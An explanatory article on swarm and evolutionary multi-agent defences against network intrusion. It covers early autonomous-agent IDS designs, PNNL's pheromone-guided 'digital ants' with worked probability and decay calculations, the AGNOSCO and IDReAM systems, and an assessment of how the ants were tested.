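# Swarm and evolutionary multi-agent defences against network intrusion

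## What problem were swarm and evolutionary defences meant to solve?

Swarm and evolutionary defences protect a computer network with many small cooperating programs instead of one central detector. These programs are usually agents, which observe their surroundings and act on them without step-by-step instruction. Designers of these defences borrowed ideas from ant colonies, the immune system and natural selection. Researchers began proposing such defences in the 1990s because they saw faults in existing intrusion detection systems.

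An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when it detects signs of an attack. James Anderson proposed the idea in 1980, and the field grew rapidly after Dorothy Denning published a model of intrusion detection in 1987. By 1998, intrusion detection was a commercial business with estimated sales of $100 million, according to *Applying Mobile Agents to Intrusion Detection and Response* (Jansen, Mell and colleagues, 1999), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

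### Signatures, anomalies and responses

Signature detection compares each event with patterns of known attacks. *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) gives the example of an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe". A signature for that file name catches the malware until an attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe". Signatures also miss a multi-step attack if no single step clearly indicates an attack.

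Anomaly detection software instead records ordinary activity for days or weeks, builds a profile from it and then flags large departures. If web traffic normally takes 13% of the bandwidth of an organisation's internet connection during working hours, a much higher share triggers an alert. This method can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless activity that is unusual. A monthly maintenance job that moves large files will look like an attack if it did not run while the profile was being built. If the profile keeps updating, an attacker can begin with a little malicious activity and increase it so slowly that it becomes part of the profile.

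Harmless activity that sets off an alert is a false positive, and an attack that sets off none is a false negative. Reducing one usually increases the other. Many organisations accept extra false positives to miss fewer attacks, even though these take up analysts' time. On a network with a million harmless events a day, a detector that flags only one in a thousand of them still produces 1,000 false positives daily.

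A detector's location determines what it can monitor. A host-based sensor runs on one machine and monitors its logs, running programs and file changes. A network-based sensor monitors the traffic that passes a particular point, often next to the firewall, so it covers many machines. But it cannot determine exactly how each machine will interpret that traffic. Jansen and colleagues describe attackers who exploit this by fragmenting or numbering packets (the small units in which networks carry data) so that the sensor and the target interpret them differently.

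A response is an action taken after detection, such as blocking traffic, isolating a machine or changing its settings, whereas an alert only informs somebody. Products that respond are called intrusion prevention systems. In 1999 the commercial ones could do little more than break a connection or block an address at the firewall. Vendors had reason to be cautious, because an attacker can exploit a response, for instance by forging a customer's address so that the defence blocks the customer.

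### The case against a single central detector

In the standard design of the early 1990s, one large program gathered the data, analysed it and decided whether an intrusion was under way. Crosbie and Spafford (1995), two computer scientists at Purdue University, set out objections to this design in a short technical report, *Defending a Computer System Using Autonomous Agents*. (A copy is dated March 1994, apparently by mistake, since it cites papers from October of that year.) Their first objection was overhead. The operating system had to record every action, which used disk space and processor time, and the detector then had to read those records. Adding a check for a new kind of attack could mean rebuilding the whole program.

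Networks made the volume of records harder to handle, because machines now had to send them to a central program. Few organisations could afford the bandwidth to send full logs, so vendors filtered and summarised them at the source. The central program then had to recognise an attack spread over several machines from summaries that might have omitted the details needed to detect it.

A central analyser is also a single point of failure. Balasubramaniyan, Garcia Fernandez and colleagues (1998), in *An Architecture for Intrusion Detection using Autonomous Agents*, noted that an intruder could disable it by crashing or slowing the machine it ran on. Distributing the sensors did not solve this problem. Gopalakrishna (2001), in *A Framework for Distributed Intrusion Detection using Interest-Driven Cooperating Agents*, observed that existing "distributed" systems still contained central components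 for analysis.

Commercial IDSs were also vulnerable because every copy of a product used the same signatures. An attacker could buy a copy, work out which signature it used for a given attack, and change the attack until the signature no longer matched. The changed attack would then evade that signature for every customer with the same product.

The last objection was speed, because alerts often went unread for some time. Jansen and colleagues described how an attacker could use that delay. An automated program breaks in with a handful of packets and installs a back door. The attacker then returns from a different address through what looks like a normal login, so blocking the original address achieves nothing. Worms, which copy themselves across a network without a user's help, made the problem worse, since each infected machine can begin attacking others before an operator has looked at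 the first alert.

These arguments are sound but incomplete, because central analysis can match events from several sensors and find an attack that none of them could identify alone. Scarfone and Mell reported in 2007 that most installations still used central management servers, often several of them, and recommended protecting the servers' traffic on a separate network. Jansen and colleagues, who favoured distribution, conceded that administrators often need to control an IDS from one place. They also conceded that, apart from scanning and worms, they could identify few attacks that were easier to detect with data from several points. The case for many cooperating detectors therefore rested more on their ability to survive attack and respond quickly than on proven gains in accuracy.

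### From fixed agents to mobile agents

Crosbie and Spafford proposed replacing the large program with many small ones. Each agent would watch one narrow aspect of a system and broadcast a message to the others when it saw something suspicious. No agent could declare an intrusion from a single observation. The system would alert a human operator only when the accumulated suspicion passed a threshold.

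In the worked example, an intruder tries to write to a protected directory on a file server. One agent detects a connection from an unfamiliar address and broadcasts a warning. A second detects the same machine requesting access to a file, which is an everyday event, but raises its suspicion level because of the earlier warning. A third does the same when the write request arrives. The earlier broadcasts have already brought a fourth agent close to its alert threshold, so when it detects the write reaching a system directory, it alerts the operator.

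An operator could add or remove agents without rebuilding the system, and if an intruder disabled one, the rest would keep working. Crosbie and Spafford wanted to breed the agents by genetic programming, a search that selects and recombines small programs, so that agents on different machines would differ and knowing how one worked would not reveal how the others did. They acknowledged that the agents would use memory and processor time and need training. They also considered letting agents slow down or kill suspicious connections, but judged it safer to leave the response to a person. They were describing a planned prototype and reported no test results.

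Barrus and Rowe (1998), in *A Distributed Autonomous-Agent Network-Intrusion Detection and Response System*, gave the exchange of warnings a definite arithmetic. Their design puts one agent on each machine and computes

alert level = danger × transferability

where danger runs from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic) and transferability from 1 (the attack suits only this machine) to 3 (it would work across the network). In their scenario somebody tries logins on machine after machine, like a burglar rattling doorknobs. A network monitor rates the danger at 2 and the transferability at 3, and the resulting level of 6 makes every host watch its logins more closely. Six more attempts on one host raise the danger to 3 and the level to 9. When a login succeeds on another host the danger goes to 4, the level reaches 12, and the agents page the administrators. A person looking at any one machine would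 have had trouble seeing the pattern.

Purdue later built AAFID (Autonomous Agents for Intrusion Detection). The system partly restored the hierarchy criticised in the first proposal, since agents reported to a supervising program on their own machine, and those programs reported to monitors above them. CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, released a second prototype to the public in September 1999. Development later stopped, though CERIAS says the project laid the groundwork for others.

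AAFID's agents stayed where an administrator put them. Jansen and colleagues asked what would change if agents were mobile, meaning programs that could move from one machine to another and continue their work there. They compared a group of mobile agents to bees that visit flowers instead of carrying them home, to an ant colony that survives the loss of hundreds of workers, and to a guard who walks the halls so that the owner doesn't have to post one in each.

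Each comparison corresponds to a practical advantage. An agent that travels to a log and analyses it there saves the bandwidth needed to move the log. Once launched, it can keep working if the central controller fails, and it can take another route round a broken link. Administrators can recall an agent that raises too many false alarms, or send out a better version. Roaming agents can also sample a network without occupying every machine, as factory inspectors sample goods. The drawback of sampling is delay. If ten agents each check one randomly chosen machine a minute in a network of 1,000, a given machine waits about 100 minutes on average for a visit. That may be soon enough to find a hidden back door, but it is far too slow to stop a fast worm.

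The NIST report also describes specific dangers. Nearly every machine would need software to receive agents, and that software is itself open to attack. Jansen and colleagues distinguished four kinds of attack: by agents on other agents, by agents on the receiving software, by a corrupted machine on the agents that visit it, and by outsiders on the receiving software. An agent that repairs or reconfigures machines may need full administrator rights, so an attacker who slipped in a false agent would gain those rights. Digital signatures on the code help, but an attacker may still make a genuine agent do harm by altering the data it carries. Travelling agents were also slower than resident software, could be bulky, and were harder to write without faults.

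In the report, Jansen and colleagues concluded that mobile agents could not improve detection at a single point or reduce false positives, and would slow detection in most cases. When responding to an intrusion, a message to software already in place would always arrive sooner than an agent, so mobility helped only where the necessary code was not yet there. They still rated research on roaming agents, attack-resistant designs and automated tracing of intruders as highly important, but warned that the ratings were only their best guess.

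### Swarms, evolved defences and immune systems

Later work falls into families according to the natural process that it imitates, with a good deal of traffic between them.

In an ant-like swarm, many simple agents follow local rules and together produce a useful result. Real ants coordinate by leaving scent trails. Software ants can leave a digital pheromone, a fading numerical mark on a machine that guides other agents, as in the "digital ants" of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. The word "swarm" also covers mathematical procedures in which no agents move through a network. In particle swarm optimisation, which Kennedy and Eberhart devised in 1995, the "particles" are candidate solutions. *Extending Network Intrusion Detection with Enhanced Particle Swarm Optimization Techniques* (2024) describes how each particle moves through the space of possible solutions,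 pulled towards the best position it has found and the best that the whole swarm has found. Such a procedure can tune a detector on one ordinary computer.

Evolved defences come from a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly selecting, recombining and mutating a population of candidates. These candidates can be detection rules or configurations of the machines being protected. Their survival depends on a score called a fitness function, which might reward a detection rule for catching attacks and penalise it for false alarms.

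Immune-inspired agents imitate the body's ability to recognise invaders it has never met. *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) presented the analogy as a step towards robust, decentralised protection. The most similar method in ordinary security practice is anomaly detection. *Immune System Approaches to Intrusion Detection* (2008), a review of the field, points out that both generate new detectors to find attackers nobody has yet described.

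These boundaries are loose. In the Purdue proposal, Crosbie and Spafford compared their agents to white blood cells, planned to evolve them, and suggested that they might migrate to the machines most at risk. *ANTIDS*, which groups network records by a method modelled on how ants sort objects, cites earlier work on combining models of immune systems and social insects.

### Autonomy, spreading and selection

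Descriptions of these systems often run together three properties that can occur separately: acting without a human, spreading between machines, and changing by selection.

A firewall that blocks an address as soon as a detector flags it acts without a human, but it stays in one place and its rules change only when somebody edits them.

A worm spreads by copying itself between machines, and a simple one carries identical code to each. Operators then have as many programs to find and stop as there are infected machines. They would have only one if the program moved without copying itself, as the tracing agent did in the Intrusion Detection Agent system, a Japanese system of the late 1990s. A manager program dispatched that agent, which then followed an intruder's trail from host to host.

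Jansen and colleagues sketched a laboratory procedure for changing attack signatures by selection. Agents receive a description of an attack and form different signatures for it. Staff launch the attack repeatedly on an isolated network, the weaker agents adjust their signatures, and the better agents become candidates for use. The agents can stay in the laboratory while their signatures change, and a person can decide whether to deploy any of the agents.

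Designers can combine the properties in different ways. One US Army research project used a genetic algorithm to assemble agents from fragments of code. A central dispatcher then sent them to other machines, where they tested for known weaknesses and reported back. The agents were mobile and evolved, but their task did not include repairing the weaknesses they found.

### Four kinds of test

The evidence for these defences varies widely in strength. The easiest test is to run a detector on recorded data, usually network traffic with the attacks already labelled, such as the widely used KDD Cup 1999 data set. This measures how well the detector separates attacks from normal activity in that recording, but not whether a response would have worked, because a recorded attacker does not react. A good score on old traffic also may not carry over to a present-day network.

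In a simulation, the agents run in a software model of a network, and researchers can vary its size or make parts of it fail. *A Self-Organising Multi-Agent System For Decentralised Forensic Investigations* (Kendrick, Criado and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator for agents that pool their local judgements by voting. Kendrick and colleagues built the simulator and report that their algorithms cut the processing needed to analyse an event by more than half and raised detection rates by up to 20% in error-prone conditions. Such results can show whether a method of cooperation is workable, but the exact figures depend on what the modellers assumed about the network, the attacks and the errors.

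A test network consists of physical or virtual machines set aside for experiments, where attacks harm nobody. The defence has to run as real software against real attacks, so the test exposes crashes, delays and the load on each machine. The network usually lacks the scale of a large organisation and the untidy behaviour of its users.

Field use provides the best evidence of how many false alarms staff can handle and what damage a mistaken response does. It provides poor evidence about missed attacks, because nobody has a complete list of the intrusions that took place.

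Some early figures come from none of these. Barrus and Rowe trained a small neural network to set alert levels and compared its output with an expert's 42 judgements on described incidents. Its recall (the share of relevant cases it found) was 0.97 and its precision (the share of its findings that were right) was 0.84. These figures measure agreement with the expert, and the test involved no network traffic. Better tests were hard to arrange. In *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a summary of NIST's guidance, Radack (2007) wrote that thorough hands-on testing was often infeasible, even for organisations that only wanted to choose a commercial product, because it was expensive and there was no standard method or set of test cases.

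## How do software ants search a network for an intruder?

Software ants check one machine after another for small signs of trouble, and an ant that finds such a sign leaves a trail of digital pheromone for the others. The designers took this method from the way real ants find food.

### How real ants use trails

An ant colony sends out scouts in random directions. A scout that finds food lays a trail of pheromone, a scented chemical, on its way home. Other ants that come across the trail tend to follow it, and they add more pheromone on their own return. *Graphs and Networks*, from the teaching site Mathigon, explains that this favours short paths because pheromone evaporates and ants take longer to travel a long path, so more of the scent disappears between trips. Once the food runs out, ants stop renewing the trail and it fades.

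Software ants coordinate by leaving marks in their surroundings, a method biologists call stigmergy. They need no leader or map, but some of them must ignore the trails. Foukia and Middlemiss (2011), in *Security in Artificial Systems*, note that a few ants in a colony always keep moving at random until they find another source of food, and that the colony's survival depends on this. If every software ant followed the first trail it met, the whole swarm could crowd around one infected machine and miss a second.

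Turtle ants forage on something like a computer network, because they travel only in the trees and their trails have to follow the branches and vines that happen to touch. Chandrasekhar, Gordon and Navlakha (2018), in *A distributed algorithm to maintain and repair the trail networks*, studied how these ants get around a broken link between branches.

### The four levels of the digital ants design

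Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) began work on digital ants in 2006. *Ant-Based Cyber Security* (Haack, Fink and colleagues, 2011) describes a hierarchy of Sensors, Sentinels, Sergeants and human Supervisors that protects one or more enclaves. An enclave is a set of machines that one organisation owns and runs under one policy.

The ants, called Sensors, each look for a single kind of evidence, such as a heavy processor load, a large number of open files or an unusual rate of network connections. None of these proves that an intruder is present. Some Sensors check for a fixed condition and keep no memory of other machines. Others compare the current machine with the last few they visited. If ten similar web servers each have about 200 files open and an eleventh has 5,000, a Sensor of the second kind could flag the eleventh even if nobody had set a limit in advance.

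PNNL had built eight Sensor types of this general kind by the time of Fink and Oehmen (2012), *Final Report for Bio-Inspired Approaches to Moving-Target Defense Strategies*. One looked for recent administrator logins, and another counted program crashes over the previous 20 days. A separate group of ants searched for malware, each carrying fragments of patterns from known malicious programs. One match was grounds for suspicion, and a swarm of ants could test the remaining fragments.

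A Sentinel is a program that stays on one machine or manages a group of machines with similar settings. It receives visiting Sensors, runs their checks and sends them on to the next machine. It also evaluates their findings. For example, a backup server may open thousands of files every night, and its Sentinel can dismiss this activity as normal for that machine. If the Sentinel classifies a finding as significant, it rewards the Sensor, which then begins to lay a trail. As more Sensors arrive, the Sentinel combines their evidence with the machine's history and the enclave's policy to determine whether there is a problem and what might fix it.

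A Sergeant is responsible for a whole enclave. It turns the Supervisor's guidance into rules for the Sentinels and creates the map the ants travel on. It can also make agreements with the Sergeants of other enclaves. For instance, an internet provider might want to send security updates straight to its customers' machines, while the customers want to control this themselves because an update can break an older program. Haack and colleagues suggested limiting a Sergeant's authority when it makes such agreements, for example by capping how much money it could spend.

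The Supervisor is a person and may look after several enclaves. In the prototype display, each Sentinel appears as a coloured square whose red, green and blue components show the activity of the file system, memory and processor. Machines that do similar work have similar colours, so a web server stands out if its square changes from blue to red. The Supervisor can use sliders to adjust how active the ants are and how much crowding the system tolerates. Haack and colleagues discouraged direct control of the agents because they expected it to interfere with the swarm's ability to adapt.

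Fink and Oehmen wrote in 2012 that their project had implemented only the Sensors and a simple version of the Sentinels of this hierarchy, and had left the more advanced reasoning of Sentinels and Sergeants for later.

An attacker can probe a fixed firewall or intrusion detection system for as long as he likes and learn how it behaves. In *Defense on the Move*, Fink, Haack and colleagues at PNNL (2014) argued that roaming ants make the defence harder to predict without changing the protected machines.

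### Ants as data packets

The digital ants that PNNL and its partners tested were simpler than the mobile agents in the NIST report because they did not carry their own code. Researchers at the University of California, Davis developed the 2011 test version, in which each ant was a single network packet. The packet held the ant's identification number, the type of evidence it was looking for, its state, its age, its direction, the machine it had just left and a few counters.

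The Sentinel stored the code for each check. An ant's type might represent the check "is a process with this name running?", and its parameter might be "cmd.exe", the Windows command prompt. When the packet arrived, the Sentinel ran the check with that parameter. If it had no code for an ant's type, it requested the code from the Sergeant. In the 2012 version, operators had to install every type in advance, and an ant of an unknown type could not run.

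This arrangement avoids one of the dangers Jansen and colleagues had identified in mobile agents, because the machines never run code that an ant brings with it. An attacker who forges an ant can make a machine run only the checks it already has. The attacker could still lay false trails, though, and the 2011 prototype could not verify that an ant was genuine. The small packet also limits the length of the parameters an ant can carry.

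Because each ant is small and there are many of them, the system can tolerate losing a few. Haack and colleagues considered sending ants by UDP, a protocol that does not check whether a packet has arrived. This uses fewer resources than a protocol that does check, but an ant may occasionally be lost on the way.

### Foraging, following, dropping and idle

At any moment a digital ant is in one of four states, and the Sentinel that receives it updates the state. Take an ant that looks for machines on which network port 31373 is open. (A port is a numbered channel for connections, and an unexpected open one can be a back door.)

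The ant starts out foraging. At each machine, the Sentinel checks the port. If the port is closed and no trail passes through the machine, the ant continues in roughly the same direction.

If the machine is part of a trail, the Sentinel will very probably switch the ant to following it. The ant then travels along the trail towards where another ant found evidence. Sentinels keep running the ant's check along the way, so the ant may find an open port before it reaches the end. If the trail disappears, the ant goes back to foraging.

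When a Sentinel finds the port open and determines that this matters, it switches the ant to dropping and gives it a new random direction. The ant then walks away from the suspicious machine, laying a trail. The Sentinels it visits do not run its check, but each records that its machine is part of a trail and which neighbour the ant came from. That neighbour is one step nearer the evidence, so a later ant can follow these records back to the source.

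After a set number of steps, the ant stops laying the trail and becomes idle. It wanders without checking anything and ignores any trails it meets. This gives it time to move away from its last discovery, because otherwise it could turn round, follow its own trail back and report the same open port again. When the idle counter reaches zero, the ant returns to foraging.

### The grid of machines

The ants move between neighbouring machines, so the system has to define which machines are neighbours. The network doesn't determine this itself, because almost any computer on an office network can send a packet to any other. The Sergeant therefore arranges a list of machines into a rectangle as close to a square as possible. Each machine has four neighbours (up, down, left and right). Neighbours on the grid may be in different buildings.

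The edges of the grid wrap round. An ant that leaves the top of a column reappears at the bottom, and one that leaves the right-hand side reappears on the left. Every machine therefore has the same number of neighbours. On a grid of 10 by 10 machines, wrapping also reduces the greatest distance between any two machines from 18 steps (between opposite corners) to 10.

In the 2011 version, an ant's direction was an angle, with 0 degrees for up and 90 for left, so an ant at 45 degrees was equally likely to go up or left. The Sentinel added a random amount to the angle at each step, so the ant's path gradually bent. Biologists call this a correlated random walk, and *A macro-level model for investigating the effect of directional bias* (2014) describes it as typical of ants and other animals. It wastes fewer steps than a purely random walk, in which an ant choosing equally among four neighbours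 would have a one-in-four chance of going straight back to the machine it had just left.

Wireless sensor networks need a different map because each device can communicate only with those within radio range. The number of neighbours varies between devices and can change over time. Haack and colleagues dropped the ants' fixed direction for these networks and made each ant leave a trail that it then tended to avoid, so that it would not search the same route twice. Trails to evidence still attracted other ants.

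### How the system creates and removes ants

Haack and colleagues tried to balance the ant population with rules that each Sentinel can apply on its own. If successful ants multiplied freely, their traffic could overload the network, but parts of it would go unwatched if too few survived.

A Sentinel counts how many ants have arrived recently. If few have arrived, it may create more, favouring types that have recently found useful evidence. If many have arrived, each arriving ant is more likely to be removed. An ant's chance of removal also rises the longer it travels past a set age. As a result, types that earn no rewards become rarer, and types that help against a current attack become more common. The Supervisor can also introduce new types.

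This resembles natural selection, but in the test version it mainly changed how many ants of each type were in use, and the checks did not mutate. Haack and colleagues warned readers not to take words such as "spawn" and "die" literally, since they only mean that one program creates or stops another.

Fink and Oehmen left these population rules off in their 2012 project to keep the system simple, but wrote that operational use would require them. They were concerned that an intruder might divide the network and shut the ants out of the part where he wanted to work. If Sentinels inside that part could create new ants when visits became rare, the search would continue there.

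### How an ant chooses its next machine

For the 2012 version PNNL replaced the angle with a calculation that puts trails and direction on the same scale. Each neighbour receives a score made up of three amounts of digital pheromone:

T = D + B + H

D is the pheromone that other ants have deposited in that direction. B is a background amount. H is a bonus for continuing in the current direction, and it makes an ant unlikely to turn back. The Sentinel works out T for every neighbour and converts the scores into probabilities:

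probability of going in direction i = Tᵢ ÷ (sum of T over all directions)

Dividing the vector's entries by their plain sum gives probabilities that add up to 1. Fink and Oehmen write the divisor with a symbol that often stands for the vector's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), but dividing by that length would not generally make the results add up to 1.

The deposited pheromone decays. With the settings that Fink and Oehmen commonly used, an ant that has found evidence deposits 20 units at each step for 15 steps, and every second the Sentinel divides the remaining amount by 1.1. After t seconds, then, a single mark has a strength of

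20 ÷ 1.1ᵗ

A trail falls to half its strength in about 7 seconds and is almost gone after a minute. The 2011 version was cruder because its Sentinels deleted a trail after a fixed interval.

Suppose an ant arrives at a machine while travelling up, and another ant left a mark there 7 seconds ago that points right. The mark now has 10.3 units. Fink and Oehmen give no standard values for the background and the heading bonus, so take 1 unit of background in every direction and a bonus of 6 for up, 2 for left, 2 for right and 0 for down. The scores are then:

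- up: 0 + 1 + 6 = 7
- left: 0 + 1 + 2 = 3
- down: 0 + 1 + 0 = 1
- right: 10.3 + 1 + 2 = 13.3

They add up to 24.3, so the ant has a 29% chance of going up, 12% of going left, 4% of going down and 55% of going right. The Sentinel places these shares end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number in that range. The ant goes up if the number is below 0.288, left if it is between 0.288 and 0.412, down if it is between 0.412 and 0.453, and right if it is higher. A draw of 0.6 sends the ant right, along the trail.

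Dividing by the Euclidean length would distort the ant's choices badly. The length is 15.4, so the four shares would add up to 1.58 and the range for turning right would begin at 0.716. Since the random number never exceeds 1, the ant would turn right only 28% of the time, and listing the directions in a different order would change its behaviour.

The same example shows how quickly a trail loses its pull:

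| Age of the mark | Units left | Chance that the ant turns right |
|---|---|---|
| New | 20 | 68% |
| 7 seconds | 10.3 | 55% |
| 15 seconds | 4.8 | 41% |
| 30 seconds | 1.1 | 27% |
| 60 seconds | 0.07 | 22% |
| No mark | 0 | 21% |

A trail lasts only if ants keep making discoveries that reinforce it. If ants add 20 units to the mark every five seconds, its strength settles between about 33 and 53 units, and the chance of turning right stays near 80%. If one ant raises a false alarm and no other ant confirms it, the alarm loses nearly all its influence within a minute.

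Fast decay also makes the trail sensitive to delays. In an early large test, some ants had to queue and took about a minute to get from one machine to the next. With a delay that long, a mark has 0.07 units left when the next ant arrives and has practically no effect.

A single ant's trail is weakest next to the suspicious machine and strongest far away, because the oldest marks have faded the most. If the ant moves one step per second, its first mark has dropped to about 5 units by the time it lays its fifteenth, which has the full 20. An ant that moved towards the strongest pheromone would go the wrong way, so the marks have to record a direction as well as an amount. When many ants leave the same machine, their paths overlap near the start and the marks there become stronger.

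Fink, Berenhaut and Oehmen (2012), in *Directional Bias and Pheromone for Discovery and Coverage on Networks*, compared how the pheromone trail and the heading bonus affected the ants' search of a two-dimensional network. Pheromone was very important for finding a target quickly. To the researchers' surprise, the heading bonus also shortened the search. It did more than pheromone to help the ants cover the whole area.

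### From a swarm to a diagnosis

When different types of ant follow trails to one machine, its Sentinel gets the results of many different checks. One ant might find an unusual number of network connections, another a new administrator account, and a third a fragment of known malware. Together, these findings are much stronger evidence of an intrusion than any one alone. Crosbie and Spafford's fixed agents accumulated suspicion in a similar way, but by broadcasting messages to one another.

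When an ant flags something harmless, the flag first attracts a few more ants instead of an analyst, and the trail fades if they find nothing. Haack and colleagues regarded these apparent false positives as useful because they direct the search towards machines that deserve a closer look. The benefit depends on how varied the ants are, because agreement between several types adds little evidence if they all respond to the same symptom, such as a busy processor.

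Recognising a swarm took more than counting ants. Fink and Oehmen defined one by the number of recent detections on neighbouring machines, the amount of pheromone pointing towards the suspected machine and how the pheromone's strength changed across the enclave. In 2012 they still had no reliable measure that combined these signs, which the system needed to run without somebody watching a screen.

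### AGNOSCO: following attacks back to their sender

Ants can also follow traces in the network traffic itself. Hilker and Schommer's *AGNOSCO* (2008) describes a system for finding machines that already contain a worm, virus or back door and are attacking others. Other programs in SANA, the University of Luxembourg's experimental defence modelled on the immune system, detect the attacks by inspecting each packet.

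When a packet reaches its destination, the receiving machine sends a small confirmation back towards the source. If the packet was malicious, or if a detector caught it on the way, the confirmation raises the pheromone value of every connection it crosses. The raised values form a trail back to the machine that sent the attack. These values belong to the connections, whereas in PNNL's system the Sentinels store pheromone on the machines.

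The value of a connection depends on the attack packets that have crossed it and on how many harmless packets have followed each of them:

value = sum over all attack packets of 20 × 0.95ᵍ

where g is the number of harmless packets since that attack packet. One attack packet raises the value by 20, and each harmless packet then reduces the total by 5%. If every fifth packet is an attack, the value settles into a range of about 88 to 108.

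AGNOSCO's agents roam the network and read these values. When an agent finds a connection with a value above 10, it follows that connection to the next machine and looks for another. When no onward connection exceeds 10, the agent stops and identifies that machine as infected. It then notifies other parts of SANA, which can disinfect or isolate the machine.

In a simulation with 75 machines and three agents, AGNOSCO took about 30 to 50 steps to identify all the infected machines and found new infections within 20 steps of their appearance. The agents added only one or two packets of traffic per step. These figures are respectable but hard to interpret, because Hilker and Schommer did not compare them with a simpler search. If an agent moves one machine per step, three perfectly coordinated agents could visit all 75 machines in 25 steps without any trails. A fairer comparison would use randomly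 wandering agents and count how often each method flagged a healthy machine as infected.

The formula suggests several weaknesses. One wrongly flagged packet keeps a connection above the threshold until 14 harmless packets have passed. If the detector wrongly flags one packet in a hundred, an ordinary busy connection will be above the threshold about 14% of the time, and an agent that arrives then will follow a trail to a healthy machine. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but would also miss infected machines that send few attacks. An intruder who uses a back door quietly may leave no trail.

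AGNOSCO's marks fade as traffic passes, whereas the digital ants' marks fade over time. On a busy connection, an old AGNOSCO mark can disappear in a fraction of a second. But if the connection falls silent, the mark stops fading, so an agent could still follow it long after staff had cleaned or removed the infected machine.

### Foukia's system: sending the response to the alarm

In the next design, trails guide the agents that respond to an attack. *Combining Immune Systems and Social Insect Metaphors* (Foukia, Hassas and colleagues, 2003) divides the work between two populations of mobile agents. The system later became known as IDReAM (Intrusion Detection and Response extended with Agent Mobility).

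The software monitors important processes on each machine and calculates how far their behaviour departs from normal. Detection agents travel round the network and react to large departures. Foukia and Middlemiss compare these agents to the immune system's T cells, which circulate in the body and look for proteins that they do not recognise as safe.

Like ants in a colony, response agents find an attack by following pheromone, so they need no message telling them where it is. When a threat is detected, artificial pheromone spreads across the network from the threatened machine, weakening with distance. Response agents wander until they encounter the pheromone, then follow it to its source and act against the attack there. For example, if the pheromone level is 16 on the threatened machine, 8 on its neighbours and 4 on the machines beyond them, an agent on a machine with a level of 4 moves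 to a neighbour with 8 and then to the source.

Unlike a single digital ant's trail, this gradient is strongest at the machine under threat, so an agent can find the machine by climbing it. Foukia and colleagues used simulations to study how parameter choices affected the system. The design itself implies a trade-off. A gradient that spreads far will reach response agents sooner, but it may also draw agents away from distant parts of the network, leaving those parts unprotected against a second attack. Response agents also have to travel to the threat, a drawback that Jansen and colleagues had seen in mobile response generally, and a fast attack can continue in the meantime.

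The three systems can lead their agents to different machines during the same attack. Suppose an infected laptop attacks a file server. AGNOSCO's trail leads to the laptop, because the laptop sent the malicious packets. Foukia's gradient leads to the server if that is where the abnormal behaviour appears. Response agents there might stop the damage, but the laptop could still attack other machines. A digital ant's trail leads to whichever machine an ant found suspicious, which could be either one.

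## How did the digital ants perform when they were tested?

Between 2009 and 2012, PNNL and its partner universities tested the digital ants on a small network, in simulations and on a supercomputer. The ants generally found their targets, but the tests left out much of what makes intrusion detection hard, including ordinary users and attackers who react to the defence.

### The 2009 worm trial

In the summer of 2009, Errin Fulp, a computer scientist at Wake Forest University, and two graduate students joined a PNNL project to test the ants on 64 computers. Fulp released a worm into the network and the ants found it, according to *Ants vs. worms*, a news article the university published that September.

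*DigitalAnts*, a project web page from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a cluster of 64 virtual machines running Linux, which was apparently the same network. The laboratory based the malware on code from a real Linux worm and wrote that the ants identified it "rapidly" although it was new to them. The laboratory rated the project at technology readiness level one, the lowest of nine levels, the highest of which is for systems proven in use.

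Neither account gives a detection time, the number of runs or how often the ants swarmed around a healthy machine. The designers intended a swarm to alert human operators, who would then investigate, so the ants didn't have to stop the worm.

The network probably suited the ants. Fulp considered the method best for large networks with many identical machines, such as those of governments, big companies and universities. A machine that behaves differently stands out on such a network. An office where every department runs its own software would be a harder test.

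Fulp planned to deploy 3,000 types of ant, each looking for different evidence. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that the researchers had already created thousands of types. By 2012 PNNL had implemented eight. Fink and Oehmen also wrote that they had implemented nine "indicators", the symptom definitions that the Sensor types use, but their table marks only four as implemented. Two more were partly finished, one was still planned, and PNNL had abandoned the other two, which would have detected changes to a browser's home page and new programs that start automatically.

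The gap between 3,000 and eight is a little smaller than it looks, because ants of the same type can have different parameters. But eight types can still detect only a limited range of symptoms, so they would miss an intruder who causes none of those symptoms.

### Ants against one detector per computer

Haack and colleagues reported the first comparison of the digital ants with another defence. They used a prototype that PNNL and Wake Forest had built with JADE, a Java toolkit for writing agents. They compared it with a "traditional IDS", which they modelled as one stationary agent on each computer. This resembles a simple host-based detector and lacks the large signature library and central console of a commercial product, so the test cannot show whether the ants would outperform such a product.

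The researchers measured the ant population as a density. At 100%, there are as many ants of each type as there are computers. At 75%, a network of 64 computers would have 48 ants of each type.

At 75% density, the ants detected threats about as quickly as the stationary agents and used 11% fewer processor cycles. That saving is smaller than the 25% reduction in the number of agents, which may be partly because moving the ants and maintaining their trails also took processor cycles. Adding more ants brought diminishing returns, though it made detection times less variable.

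The result also depends on how often the stationary agents checked for symptoms, which Haack and colleagues don't state. If a stationary agent checks for a symptom once a minute, it will notice a new one after 30 seconds on average. Checking twice as often would cut the average to 15 seconds but use about twice as much processor time. A different schedule could therefore have made either defence look faster or less processor-intensive.

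Because density counts each type separately, the swarm grows with the number of types. On 64 computers, a density of 75% means 384 ants with eight types. With the 3,000 types that Fulp planned, the same density would mean 144,000 ants, or 2,250 per computer. A stationary agent would also need to run more checks, so the ants might keep their relative advantage in processor time. However, the ants would also have to travel across the network.

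In a second comparison, pheromone trails reduced the detection time by 34%. A trail cannot help the first ant that finds the evidence, so the gain presumably came from other ants reaching the same machine sooner.

Without pheromone, the ants in this test chose their next machine at random. If they also lost their tendency to keep going in one direction, the control was rather weak. Fink, Berenhaut and Oehmen later found that this tendency also shortens a search, so the ants might have gained part of the 34% without trails.

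Haack and colleagues took these figures from *A Comparison of Static to Biologically Modeled Intrusion Detection Systems* (2010), the master's thesis of Williams, one of the two students in the 2009 trial. Fulp chaired the thesis committee and co-authored the later paper, so the paper does not independently confirm the results. Haack and colleagues called the results preliminary and asked for more experiments. They did not report detection times in seconds, the number of runs or the false positive rate.

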